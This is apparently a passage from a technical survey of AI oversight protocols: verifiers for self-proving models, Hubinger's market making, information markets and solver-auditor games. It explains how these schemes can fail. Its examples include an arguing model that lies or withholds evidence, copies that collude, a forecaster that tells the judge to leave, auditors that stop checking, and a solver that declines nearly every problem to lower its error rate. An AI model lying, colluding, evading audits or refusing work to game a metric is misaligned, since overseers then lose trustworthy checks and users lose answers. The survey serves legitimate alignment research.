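A developer can avoid the risk of a badly trained verifier by writing the verifier by hand. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train only the prover. For example, suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. To prove it, the model sends the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

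84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, so it can't be greater than 6. No model, however powerful, could get this verifier to accept a wrong answer.

Other verifiers use random checks and have a small soundness error s, the highest probability that they accept a wrong answer. This limit applies to every question and every prover, whereas the model's ability to prove its answers is averaged over questions. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if it gives an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β on questions drawn from a given distribution. Such a model must be correct at least β − s of the time. If β is 95% and s is 1%, the model is right on at least 94% of questions. The verifier accepts at most 1% of the model's few wrong answers, so fewer than one in a thousand accepted answers are wrong.

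The verifier therefore keeps a worst-case guarantee against false answers, but may have to reject some true ones that the model can't prove. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this check happens when someone uses the model. Most work on prover-verifier games instead uses the verifier for training.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train the prover. It can imitate records of successful proofs, or practice with the verifier and earn a reward whenever the verifier accepts. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use widely, as an implementation of the second method. But the automatic checkers that compute these rewards don't always check a proof. In Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only training, the checker compared the final answer with a stored one, which wouldn't exist for a new question.

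### One prover for tasks that need human judgment

Writing a verifier by hand requires an exact definition of a correct answer. In theory, a verifier that questions a single prover can decide every problem in PSPACE, the same class as debate. But the proof of this classical result uses a full mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. Debate doesn't need such a description, and its theorem still holds if the computation queries an oracle. This is a major reason safety researchers turned to debate.

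Chen and colleagues recover part of this advantage with a single prover, for computations that are robust to a fraction ε of wrong oracle answers. Their most efficient protocol works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the computation and lists every question for the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change the list later.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
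3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle, which here means asking people.

Suppose a computation uses a million human judgments and is robust to errors in 1% of them. If the result is false, more than 10,000 answers on the list must be wrong, so 459 random checks will find at least one of them 99% of the time.

This guarantee holds for every question, but only against provers too weak to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography that holds against any prover but requires more work from the verifier. The number of checks grows with the number of levels in the computation, where each level contains questions that depend on earlier answers. The verifier's other work also grows with the size of the computation.

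Robustness is also harder to achieve when questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the first judgment in a literature review decides which of two databases to search, and every later question is about the papers found there. A prover that gets the first answer wrong can answer all the later questions correctly and still review the wrong papers. Random checks would probably miss the one false entry. Chen and colleagues' definition therefore counts this as a single error, even though it changes every later question. The review is robust only if both databases would lead to the same conclusion.

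Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as a majority vote on each question, could make many tasks robust. Redundancy doesn't help much with the earlier contract of 100 passages and 101 voters on each, because 51 wrong votes out of 10,100 can still change the result. The verifier would need to check about 910 random votes to catch a false result 99% of the time, while one person could read all 100 passages.

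## Market making: paying an AI to change the predicted verdict

A verifier that checks randomly chosen judgments needs to know how the prover's computation uses them. Market making requires less of the judge, who only reads arguments and then states a belief. One AI predicts that belief, and a second is rewarded for finding arguments that change the prediction.

### The algorithm

*AI safety via market making* calls the forecasting model M and the arguing one Adv, short for adversary. For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

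1. M reads the question and any arguments so far, and states p_t, the probability that the judge will finally answer "yes". The subscript t counts the steps, starting from 0.
2. Adv reads the same text, asks M for any predictions it wants, and writes an argument.
3. The argument joins the text, and M makes a new prediction, p_{t+1}.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions stop changing or the process reaches a set number of rounds.
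5. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability of "yes", p*.

Each model then tries to minimize its own loss at every step:

M's loss = −p* ln p_t − (1 − p*) ln(1 − p_t)

Adv's loss = −|p_{t+1} − p_t|

M's loss is lowest when p_t equals p*. Adv's reward is the size of the change in M's prediction, in either direction.

Suppose the question is whether the judge will choose Bali over Alaska, and M hasn't yet learned to anticipate Adv's arguments. The judge ends up 70% in favor of Bali.

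| M's prediction | M's loss | Adv's next argument | Adv's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.63 | The passport will not arrive in time | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1.19 | Expedited service takes only two weeks | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | Nothing that changes the prediction | 0 |

Adv argues against Bali and then for it, because it has no fixed side. After enough training, M should predict 70% from the start, since its prediction already accounts for both the objection and the reply. Adv then gets no reward for either argument. M's loss stays at 0.61 even for a perfect forecast, because the judge remains unsure.

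Hubinger also gives a version for open questions, in which M assigns a probability to every answer the judge might write. Adv's reward is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly M's old prediction forecasts its new one:

Adv's reward = Σ new(a) ln(new(a) / old(a)), summed over all answers a

Hubinger sees market making as having an advantage over debate because Adv can argue for any answer that might persuade the judge, whereas a debate exposes the judge to the best arguments for only two answers.

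### A market in the judge's opinion

Adv's reward imitates the profit of a trader who can influence the event being traded. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the event happens costs p dollars, and a share that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 1 − p. A trader with a budget of B dollars can change the event's probability to p_a and then buy whichever share has become underpriced. The average payout is:

B · max(p_a / p, (1 − p_a) / (1 − p))

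A trader who has $100 and can raise the probability from 50% to 80% after buying at 50 cents a share gets back $160 on average. Adv's reward only approximates this incentive. In the market, the same $100 would return $250 for raising a probability from 20% to 50% but $160 for lowering it from 50% to 20%, while Adv earns 0.3 for either change.

A much larger difference is that M's forecast is scored against the judge's final opinion. A market on an election pays out according to who won, so a trader who knows better than the crowd can profit from the truth. If the invoices add up to $51,300 but the judge will believe $51,400 after hearing every available argument, M's correct forecast is $51,400.

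In *Of arguments and wagers*, Paul Christiano (2020) makes the same point about a scheme from 2014, in which two experts bet on which of them will persuade a judge, "not about the facts on the ground". If each expert will stake $200 to win $100, the judge can take both bets, pay the winner $100, collect $200 from the loser, and keep the difference as compensation for listening to the arguments. If the experts agree on the odds, the judge can use those odds without hearing the arguments.

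One reader objected that the odds would depend on which expert was richer or more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that this does no harm if one expert is willing to risk as much as the judge's time is worth. But the scheme also needs at least one expert who wants to argue for the truth. Market making doesn't require such a motive, because it rewards Adv for any argument that changes M's prediction.

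Since only the judge's opinion counts, a forecast can also settle because the judge has stopped reading the arguments. One commenter imagined M telling the judge to run out of the room. The judge would then never read what Adv writes, so M's predictions would settle immediately.

Another commenter asked about questions that take much longer to settle than any in training. Their example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict whatever the judge believes at that point, which may be close to arbitrary. Hubinger would rather train on questions where the predictions settle, but could not say what M would do with harder ones.

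### Citing the forecaster's own predictions

Rohin Shah argued in the comments that market making is much weaker than debate, because a debate judge only has to decide which side is right about a small disagreement, while a market-making judge has to work out the answer from the arguments. If each argument can add only two numbers, a sum of N numbers takes on the order of N arguments, compared with about log N rounds of debate. For the 1,024 invoices, that means 1,023 additions instead of ten rounds of debate. Adv can't save time by stating subtotals, because the judge has no reason to believe them. Shah concluded that market making corresponds to NP and debate to PSPACE.

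Hubinger answered that Adv could cite M's predictions about other questions. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a single invoice is the amount on it.
- The sum of a larger block is z, because M predicts x for the first half and y for the second, and x + y = z.

Suppose M predicts $51,400 for all the invoices, but $25,800 for the first half and $25,500 for the second. Adv cites the two halves, the judge adds them up, and the answer becomes $51,300. Adv earns a reward, which M can prevent only by predicting $51,300 in the first place.

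Hubinger's proof applies this reasoning from the bottom up. M must be right about every invoice, or Adv could show the judge the real one. It must then be right about every pair, every block of four, and so on up to the total. Hubinger calls such a market unexploitable, meaning that no argument from Adv would change any of M's predictions. The judge then needs to do only one addition, however long the list is. The rest of the work happens in training, which must get M to answer correctly about all 2,047 blocks, from single invoices to the whole pile.

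*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extends the argument from sums to computer programs. For example, a program halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The program takes 111 steps to get from 27 to 1. A judge who can carry out only one step sees that 27 leads to 82. If M predicts 110 steps from 82, the judge can conclude that 27 takes 111. The proof starts with numbers one step from the end and works backward.

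The same method works for any program that always halts. The judge checks a single step and relies on M for the rest. With an optimal M, market making can therefore solve every problem in R, the class of problems that some program can solve given enough time and memory. This version requires pointers, which let an argument refer to a text of any length while the judge opens only the relevant part.

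Hubinger proves that market making without pointers can still solve every problem in EXP, which contains PSPACE and consists of the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. In that proof, Adv's arguments concern small parts of the program's state at a given step. The judge can read a question about one of these parts even if the step number is enormous, since 2³⁰⁰ has only 91 digits.

These results require M to be far more capable than any real model could be. One commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that solves such hard problems in general, so a real M would fall short of the equilibrium and the proofs would not establish that it was safe. Hubinger broadly agreed but did not think this counted against the proposal. Hubinger took it to mean that researchers also need guarantees that hold away from the equilibrium.

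### Circular support and early mistakes

Shah objected mainly that the reply requires the judge to trust M about things the judge cannot check. M makes many mistakes early in training. If Adv cites one and the judge believes it, the resulting verdict trains M to make another mistake.

The sum avoids this because each citation refers to a smaller block, and the chain ends at an invoice the judge can read. Other arguments may have no such order. In Shah's circular example, M's predictions that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8 support each other. If the judge accepts no other kind of argument, Adv can't change either prediction, so a market can be unexploitable even when its predictions are wrong.

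Shah conceded that this might not matter in practice, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, and all of them would have to fail in the same way. Another commenter suggested that the judge should find arguments from simpler cases more convincing. Suppose M gives the wrong sum for a list that ends in 12, but correctly predicts 143 for the rest of the list. Adv can use this to show that the sum is 155. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to longer ones. Both commenters agreed that this is harder outside computation, where it is often unclear which of two cases is simpler.

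Even with a clear order, small errors can accumulate. One commenter pointed out that in a long chain of citations, M has probably made a mistake somewhere, so training may not reward the correct answer. For example, if M has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each of the 1,023 additions right, it will get all of them right only 36% of the time.

### Revealing one coin at a time

Shah also questioned whether training would lead to the truth when Adv shows the judge real evidence instead of citing M. Suppose M and Adv can see 1,000 coins, of which 600 landed heads. Adv has ten turns and can show the judge one coin per turn. The judge estimates the total number of heads by adding the heads seen so far to half the unseen coins, so the estimate starts at 500.

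If Adv chooses the coins at random, M can't know which ones the judge will see. On average, six of the ten will be heads, which gives a final estimate of:

6 + 990/2 = 501

M's best first prediction is therefore about 501, although the truth is 600. Each head that Adv reveals raises M's prediction by about 0.4, and each tail lowers it by about 0.6. Adv earns an average of 0.48 per coin. If M predicted the truth regardless of what Adv revealed, Adv would earn nothing, so Adv gains by keeping M unsure.

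The judge could avoid the problem with a better strategy, such as the one Hubinger described for sums. Shah thought it unreasonable to assume people could find such a strategy for every question they want to ask.

Shah suspected that convergence might fail even when Adv has enough turns to reveal every coin, because Adv could sometimes choose to say nothing. This could happen with a single coin and a single turn. Suppose the coin landed heads, but the judge gives heads a 50% chance unless Adv reveals the coin. Suppose also that the last reward compares M's prediction with the judge's final belief, which is one of Hubinger's options.

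| M's prediction | Reward for showing the coin | Reward for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Adv does better by staying silent if M predicts the truth, and by showing the coin if M predicts the verdict that would follow silence. In the only equilibrium, Adv shows the coin half the time and M predicts 75%.

More turns help in this case. If Adv considers only its present reward, M's first prediction with T turns is:

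1 − 1/2^(T+1)

With five turns, this is 98.4%. The judge probably sees the coin eventually, so M can safely predict something close to the truth. But this works only when the evidence fits within the available turns, and 1,000 coins do not fit if Adv has ten turns.

### Why Adv has to be shortsighted

The scheme resembles an older idea in Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, which proposes paying an untrusted expert every time the buyer changes their mind. The buyer can verify each piece of evidence but doesn't know what the expert is holding back. If the expert stopped while the buyer still had the wrong answer, the remaining evidence could earn another payment. The most profitable strategy should therefore leave the buyer with the right conclusion, though not necessarily with all the evidence.

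The buyer might cheat by privately accepting the evidence but refusing to admit it. To prevent this, Grace proposes that the buyer commit to acting on their stated belief or betting on it.

According to Hubinger, Christiano eventually rejected Grace's proposal because an expert who plans ahead could earn more by revealing information in tiny pieces. Suppose 50 of 100 coins landed heads, and the expert earns the size of each change in the buyer's estimate of the number of heads. Showing all the coins at once leaves the estimate at 50 and earns nothing. Showing them one at a time changes it by 0.5 each time and earns 50 in total.

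Market making removes some of this incentive by rewarding Adv for changing M's prediction instead of the judge's belief. If M predicts that Adv will reveal all 100 coins, it predicts 50 throughout, and Adv gets no reward for revealing any single coin. But an Adv that plans ahead can still gain reward if M can't predict what Adv will reveal next. Hubinger therefore requires Adv to be myopic. At each step, Adv should reveal everything that moves the prediction in its chosen direction, without saving anything for later.

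Hubinger and Shah disagreed about what this requirement rules out. Shah thought that revealing random coins, or sometimes revealing nothing, could be the best strategy even for an Adv that considers only the present step, as long as M has adapted to that strategy. Hubinger said that such an Adv isn't myopic in the required sense, because it takes into account how its own strategy has shaped M's predictions. A properly myopic Adv treats M as fixed and chooses whichever argument changes M's prediction most. The single-coin example is a problem even under this stricter definition, because an Adv that treats M's prediction as fixed still has a reason to stay silent when M predicts the truth.

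Shah then asked how to train such an Adv, and guessed that M would not converge to the truth in the coin example even with unlimited data and model capacity. Shah thought convergence would be easier to prove for debate, because debate is zero-sum. Hubinger suggested starting with a training method that rewards only the current step, then adding checks for longer-term planning.

In one such check, the judge estimates, with M's help, the probability that M or Adv isn't myopic, and training adds this probability to that model's loss. M needs checking too, because its predictions can influence the judge's answers. For example, it might choose predictions that make the judge's later answers easier to forecast.

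Debate has a similar requirement, but over a whole debate instead of a single step. A debater should care only about winning the current debate, because one that cared about later debates might behave well in training just to be deployed. Hubinger argues that single-step myopia should be easier to verify, since a developer only has to detect whether a model is planning ahead at all, not how far. This advantage is plausible, but Hubinger also says it is "still pretty unknown" whether the proposed checks would work.

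A myopic Adv may also lie. Suppose a false argument raises M's prediction from 50% to 90%. Adv earns 0.4 for the lie and can earn another 0.4 on the next turn by exposing it. Hubinger hopes to make exposure reliable by saving a copy of Adv with each argument, which the next Adv can question and inspect. M would then learn to expect lies to be exposed, so they would stop changing its prediction. But if some lies go undetected, M learns to predict that the judge will believe them.

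### A test with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version of market making with existing language models. Two copies of the same model played the market maker and the trader. The market maker gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then wrote an argument intended to change that probability as much as possible, and the market maker gave a new judgment in response.

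The process stopped after ten judgments, or earlier if the highest and lowest of the last three probabilities differed by no more than 0.2.

The researchers compared the accuracy of the last judgment with that of the first. They used 16 models from three families and five sets of questions with two possible answers. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
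|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral common sense (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and fell in 22. Results varied widely between models. The largest Llama model gained 17 points on common misconceptions, while the other three Llama models gained an average of one point. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each became less accurate on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues report that medium-sized models tended to gain the most. They attribute this to large models having less room to improve and very small ones being unable to use the arguments well.

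They also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate produced larger gains over its own starting point in some configurations.

The experiment did not test Hubinger's central idea, because it had no separate judge whose belief the market maker had to predict, and neither model was trained for its role. The researchers instead scored the market maker's own answer against the correct one. The results therefore show that a model often improves its answers after reading arguments against them. Some of this gain may come from having more chances to think, since the main comparison was with the model's first answer.

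The stopping rule was also loose. Probabilities of 45%, 55% and 40% would count as settled, even though the answer changes twice. The experiment provides little evidence about deception, because Gho and colleagues assumed that both models participated in good faith. They list resistance to deceptive traders as an open question. The same model also played both roles, so the experiment did not test the case where Adv is much more capable than the judge.

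### Paying for information that improves a decision

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from yes-or-no forecasts to any decision. It starts with a problem that arises even when a buyer can inspect information before paying for it. In the paper's example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows a claim that would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%, and some context that would then lower it to 20%.

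Suppose the buyer values information by how much it should improve the average score of their forecast, where the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The claim alone seems to be worth:

0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31

The claim and the context together are worth only 0.04. The seller therefore earns more by leaving out the context.

Their solution for markets lets the buyer purchase information about the information on offer. A language model inspects each offer for the buyer and can itself consult the market before deciding what to buy. This process can repeat to any chosen depth.

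The buyer also has to remember what they learn along the way when they make the original decision. Suppose someone is choosing between rice and legumes. One seller warns that raw legumes are toxic, and another explains that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses the second fact only to evaluate the warning and then forgets it, they will choose rice even though boiled legumes would be better. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a protocol that keeps this information is at least as good, on average, as any other protocol in which decisions depend only on purchased information.

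For training AI, they propose a different mechanism. Copies of the same model take turns adding information until one of them declines. After each message, the judge's best decision may change. Once all the messages are in, the judge estimates how much each change helped:

reward for message n = E[U(decision after n) − U(decision before n) | all messages] − cost of message n

Here U is the value of a decision to the judge, and E is the average given everything the judge now knows. The important difference from Hubinger's rule is that a message has to improve the decision, not just change it. The forecasting example shows the effect, ignoring costs and assuming that M's prediction simply follows the judge's current belief:

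| Message | Judge's forecast | Reward for any change | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 10% → 40% | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Context | 40% → 20% | 0.20 | +0.09 |

The misleading claim now loses points because 40% scores worse than 10% against the final estimate. The copy that adds the context gains points.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in equilibrium, the model's first message is one that no later copy can profitably challenge, and later copies stay silent. Of these messages, the first copy chooses the one that seems most valuable to the judge. The number of copies can't have a fixed limit, because the game isn't zero-sum and a group of fixed size could collude to maximize its total reward. The possibility that another copy will expose the colluding copies is meant to prevent this.

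The equilibrium doesn't always lead to the best decision, however. Suppose the judge prefers option A, but option B is actually better by 1 point. A message that takes few points to produce would reveal this, but another such message would seem to refute it. A third message would expose the refutation, but it takes 100 points to produce. No copy will spend 100 points to gain 1, so the refutation would go unanswered. The first copy foresees this and never mentions B. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from this silence can't exceed some measure of the points needed to defend the right information, but have not yet found a bound.

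## When checking costs something

The cost of producing information causes a more general problem in financial markets. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that if prices already reflected everything anyone could learn, nobody would earn anything by learning it. Traders would stop paying for research, and prices would have no research to reflect. But if nobody did research, the first trader to do some would profit, as long as it was cheap enough, so that situation can't last either.

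Market making has the same weakness if searching for arguments takes effort. Once the forecast settles, the arguing AI has no reason to keep searching, and then nothing keeps the forecast accurate.

Grossman and Stiglitz resolve the paradox with a market whose prices are only partly informative. Traders in their model can pay a cost c to learn part of a risky asset's return in advance, but nobody can learn the rest. Those who pay buy when the news is good and sell when it is bad. Their trades move the price, so other traders can learn from it for free. Random changes in the asset's supply also move the price, which partly hides the news. In equilibrium, paying for the information is as good a choice as going without it.

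For one standard kind of risk-averse trader and normally distributed returns, the share of the learnable information that the price reveals is:

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the learnable part of the return, not the sensitivity of an argument. The traders' risk aversion is a, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the rest. If a and n are both 1, the price reveals 98% of the information at a cost of 0.01, 89% at 0.05 and 35% at 0.25. Above a cost of about 0.35, nobody pays and the price reveals nothing.

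The amount of random supply doesn't appear in the formula. When random supply hides more of the news, more traders pay to learn it, until the price is as informative as before. But if there is no random supply, the price reveals all the news and the market has no equilibrium.

### How large an error survives

Informed traders in a stock market profit at the expense of the uninformed. A sponsor who wants a good forecast can pay for information directly, using Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, describe it as a sequence of traders who can each replace the current forecast with their own. If a trader changes the probability of what turns out to be the true outcome from p to q, they receive:

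b(ln q − ln p)

A trader who makes the forecast worse has to pay. The sponsor chooses a number b that scales all the payments. When the payments are added up, the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the sponsor's total depends only on the first and last forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or about 0.69b.

Now let p be the market's probability of "yes" and q the trader's own. The trader's expected profit from changing the forecast to q is b times the relative entropy of q from p, which is the same as the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Hubinger used for open questions:

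expected profit = b[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Near p = 0.5, this is approximately:

expected profit ≈ 2b(q − p)²

Because the profit depends on the square of the difference, small corrections earn very little. If making a correction costs c, a trader will bother only if 2b(q − p)² is greater than c. The market therefore leaves errors uncorrected up to a size of about:

√(c/2b)

At a cost of 2 per correction, the results are:

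| b | Largest possible subsidy | Error that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 277 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 1,733 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.01 |

Making the forecast ten times as accurate takes a hundred times the subsidy. When the market is confident, a somewhat smaller subsidy is enough to get an error corrected. With b = 100 and a forecast of 95%, the error left uncorrected is about 0.04 or 0.05 instead of 0.10.

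Traders usually have to pay for research before they know what it will show, so the same formula applies to the change they expect in their own belief. A market like this works best when a single fact decides the question. When b is 100, one check that would settle a 50% question is worth 69 points, so a trader will pay 2 for it. But if the answer depends on 100 small checks that cost 2 each, a subsidy of 69 can cover at most 34 of them.

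The cost of checking is a smaller problem for Hubinger's rule for yes-or-no questions, which gives a reward of k points times the size of the change in the forecast. If checking costs c points, errors smaller than c/k go uncorrected, so ten times the accuracy takes only ten times the reward.

### Harsher penalties and fewer audits

In a market, the cost of checking limits how accurate the forecast becomes. When one AI checks another's work, the checker's effort also affects how the other AI behaves. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a game between a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to have an answer checked. The game is based on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance and severity of punishment. In the game, the auditor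 also weighs gains against costs.

In slightly simplified notation, the solver gains g from a wrong answer, because training can reward answers that merely look good, and loses L if an audit exposes the error. The auditor gains R for catching a wrong answer, loses F for auditing a correct one, and loses a further k on every audit.

If the solver never made errors, the auditor would stop auditing. The solver would then start making errors, which would bring the auditor back, and that in turn would make the solver careful again. The only equilibrium is one in which both players mix their choices, which requires each to be indifferent between its two options. The solver is indifferent when its gain from an error equals its expected loss:

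g = L × audit rate, so audit rate = g/L

The auditor is indifferent when an average audit earns nothing:

R × error rate − F × (1 − error rate) − k = 0, so error rate = (F + k)/(R + F)

The solver's penalty L affects only the audit rate, and the cost of an audit affects only the error rate. The table changes one value at a time from a baseline of g = 1, L = 4, R = 9, F = 1 and k = 1.

| | Answers audited | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that escape audit |
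|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Penalty doubled to 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Audit cost halved to 0.5 | 25% | 15% | 11.3% |
| Reward for a catch raised to 19 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |

Doubling the penalty doesn't reduce the number of errors made. It halves the number of audits, so more errors go undetected. Audits that use fewer resources reduce errors, because the auditor then keeps auditing even when errors are rarer.

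This result comes from research on inspectors and the people they inspect, where economists and political scientists call it the paradox of penalties. Agarwal and colleagues don't present it as new. Laboratory experiments only partly support it. Harsher punishment makes inspectors check less, but it also deters offenders more than the equilibrium predicts.

A developer can raise the reward for a catch as much as it likes, since training rewards are only numbers. With R = 199, the error rate falls to 1%. But the auditor then loses 2 points on 99 of every 100 audits and gains 198 on the one that catches an error, so it needs many audits to learn that auditing is worthwhile. The auditor also earns reward from the solver's errors, which could encourage the two to collude.

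Setting the audit rate by rule works better than leaving it to the auditor. If the rules require the auditor to check slightly more than 25% of answers, the solver always does better by answering correctly. The paradox also disappears, because doubling the penalty now halves the number of audits needed without bringing back any errors. The verifier gained the same advantage in the earlier game by committing to random spot checks.

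Agarwal and colleagues propose a version of this for training. The auditor reads every answer and flags any that seem wrong. A more expensive judge, such as a person or a debate, reviews all flagged answers and a random sample of the others. Neither the auditor nor the AI that wrote the answers can predict which unflagged answers the judge will review, and both can lose points when the judge finds an error that the auditor missed.

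Suppose the judge rejects 90% of the wrong answers it reviews and 10% of the right ones. If the auditor never flags anything and the judge reviews 5% of answers, a wrong answer is only four percentage points more likely than a right one to bring a penalty:

0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.04

The penalty must then exceed 25 times the solver's gain from an error. If the auditor flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the difference rises to 54 percentage points, and a penalty of twice the gain is enough. Random review alone can therefore deter errors, but it requires either very large penalties or an auditor that flags wrong answers much more often than right ones.

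### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchains have this problem in practice. In 2015, Loi Luu and colleagues named it the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*. At the time, blockchains such as Ethereum relied on computers called miners to check one another's blocks of transactions but paid them only for adding new blocks. A miner who skipped a long check got a head start on the next block. An attacker could make the checks longer by submitting programs that took a lot of computation to verify. Miners then had to choose between falling behind and accepting blocks they hadn't checked.

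That July, some Bitcoin miners who had skipped validation built on an invalid block and lost their rewards when the rest of the network rejected the chain. Luu and colleagues recommended limiting the work needed to check a block, so that miners gain little by skipping it. In the solver-auditor game, this corresponds to lowering k.

### Changing the rewards during training

The equilibrium of the solver-auditor game is also unstable. With the starting values above, suppose the audit rate drops from 25% to 20%. An error now gains the solver 1 point but loses it 0.8 on average, so errors become more common. Auditing then becomes worthwhile and the audit rate rises past 25%, which makes errors a net loss for the solver. Once the error rate falls below 20%, auditing is no longer worthwhile and the audit rate drops again. Both players are indifferent at the equilibrium, so neither has an incentive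 to return to it after leaving, and training can cycle.

Agarwal and colleagues try to keep the models near a better point than the equilibrium, one where the solver is right and the auditor rarely has to intervene. No fixed set of rewards makes this point stable, but the models change only gradually in training, so a controller that changes the rewards often enough might keep them close to it.

An experiment tested this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Hidden tests determined whether the program was correct.

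In each of 80 rounds, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, trained both models with it and measured how well they did on other problems. A correct program that the auditor left alone scored 1, a caught bug 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected bug −1. To choose the next set, the controller drew a random score for each set around that set's recent average and picked the highest. It drew more widely for sets it had tried less, so they could be picked even if their averages were lower.

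The main measure was the hallucination rate, which here means the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program. On 200 held-out problems, the final rates were:

| Training method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
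| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The rate with changing rewards was 52% lower than the best baseline's. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.8% with changing rewards and 84.0% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1.

Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems than the one trained with rewards of 0 or 1, and it declined so often that the pair's total score was lower than the original model's. But it mostly declined problems it would have failed. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, it failed 99% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 85% of all problems.

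The baselines make the comparison less impressive. Two of them gave the solver zero points both for declining and for a wrong program, so it had no reason to decline. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with 0.1 points for declining, it declined 97.5% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 1%. A solver can therefore get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every problem. The remaining baseline, with the default rewards, gave 0.1 points both for declining and for an undetected wrong program, and took away a point for a detected one. Under those rewards, declining was better than submitting a wrong program only if the auditor was checking.

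Partway through training with the default rewards, the auditor had all but stopped checking and was silent 99.7% of the time. It lost no points for staying silent about a bug, but lost 0.15 points for a test that failed to expose the bug and 2 points for an invalid test. In line with their theory, Agarwal and colleagues say the auditor went silent because auditing was no longer worthwhile once correct programs became common. But about 60% of samples on the held-out problems were still wrong programs, so there were still many bugs to find. The difficulty of writing a good test probably mattered at least as much.

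It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. The controller used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. Rotating through the sets might have worked just as well, but none of the main baselines does this. Each method also had only one training run.

### Paying for evidence

Hossain and colleagues try to get more from a market by paying for the evidence behind a forecast as well as for the forecast itself. Their evidence market changes Hanson's rule so that b falls as good evidence accumulates. If a trader's evidence lowers b from b₀ to b₁, their expected profit is:

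b₀ × relative entropy of q from p + (b₀ − b₁) × H(q)

H(q) is the entropy of the trader's belief, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is largest when the trader is most uncertain. The first part pays for improving the forecast, and the second pays for the evidence. A trader can collect the second part without risk by leaving the forecast unchanged. The sponsor's largest possible loss is the same as under Hanson's rule with the initial value of b.

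For evidence that lowers b from 100 to 90, a trader who agrees with the market earns an average of 6.9 points at a forecast of 50%, 2.0 at 95% and 0.6 at 99%. Hossain and colleagues see this as an advantage, since evidence is worth more when the market is uncertain. But they assume traders already have their evidence and leave out the cost of finding it. If finding it costs 3 points, a trader who agrees with a 95% forecast has no incentive to look, even though the forecast may be wrong. A trader who already suspects an error can still profit by correcting the forecast.

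Paying for evidence also lowers b, which makes later corrections less profitable. With a cost of 2, lowering b from 100 to 25 doubles the error that survives near 50%, from 0.1 to 0.2.

The market can also settle questions that no future event will answer, such as which of two language models is better at a task. Here the evidence is test questions with their answers. Once enough have come in, each model's score is the share it answers correctly, and the market picks the winner at random, with better odds for the higher-scoring model. The random choice limits what a trader can gain by holding back questions that would count against their bet.

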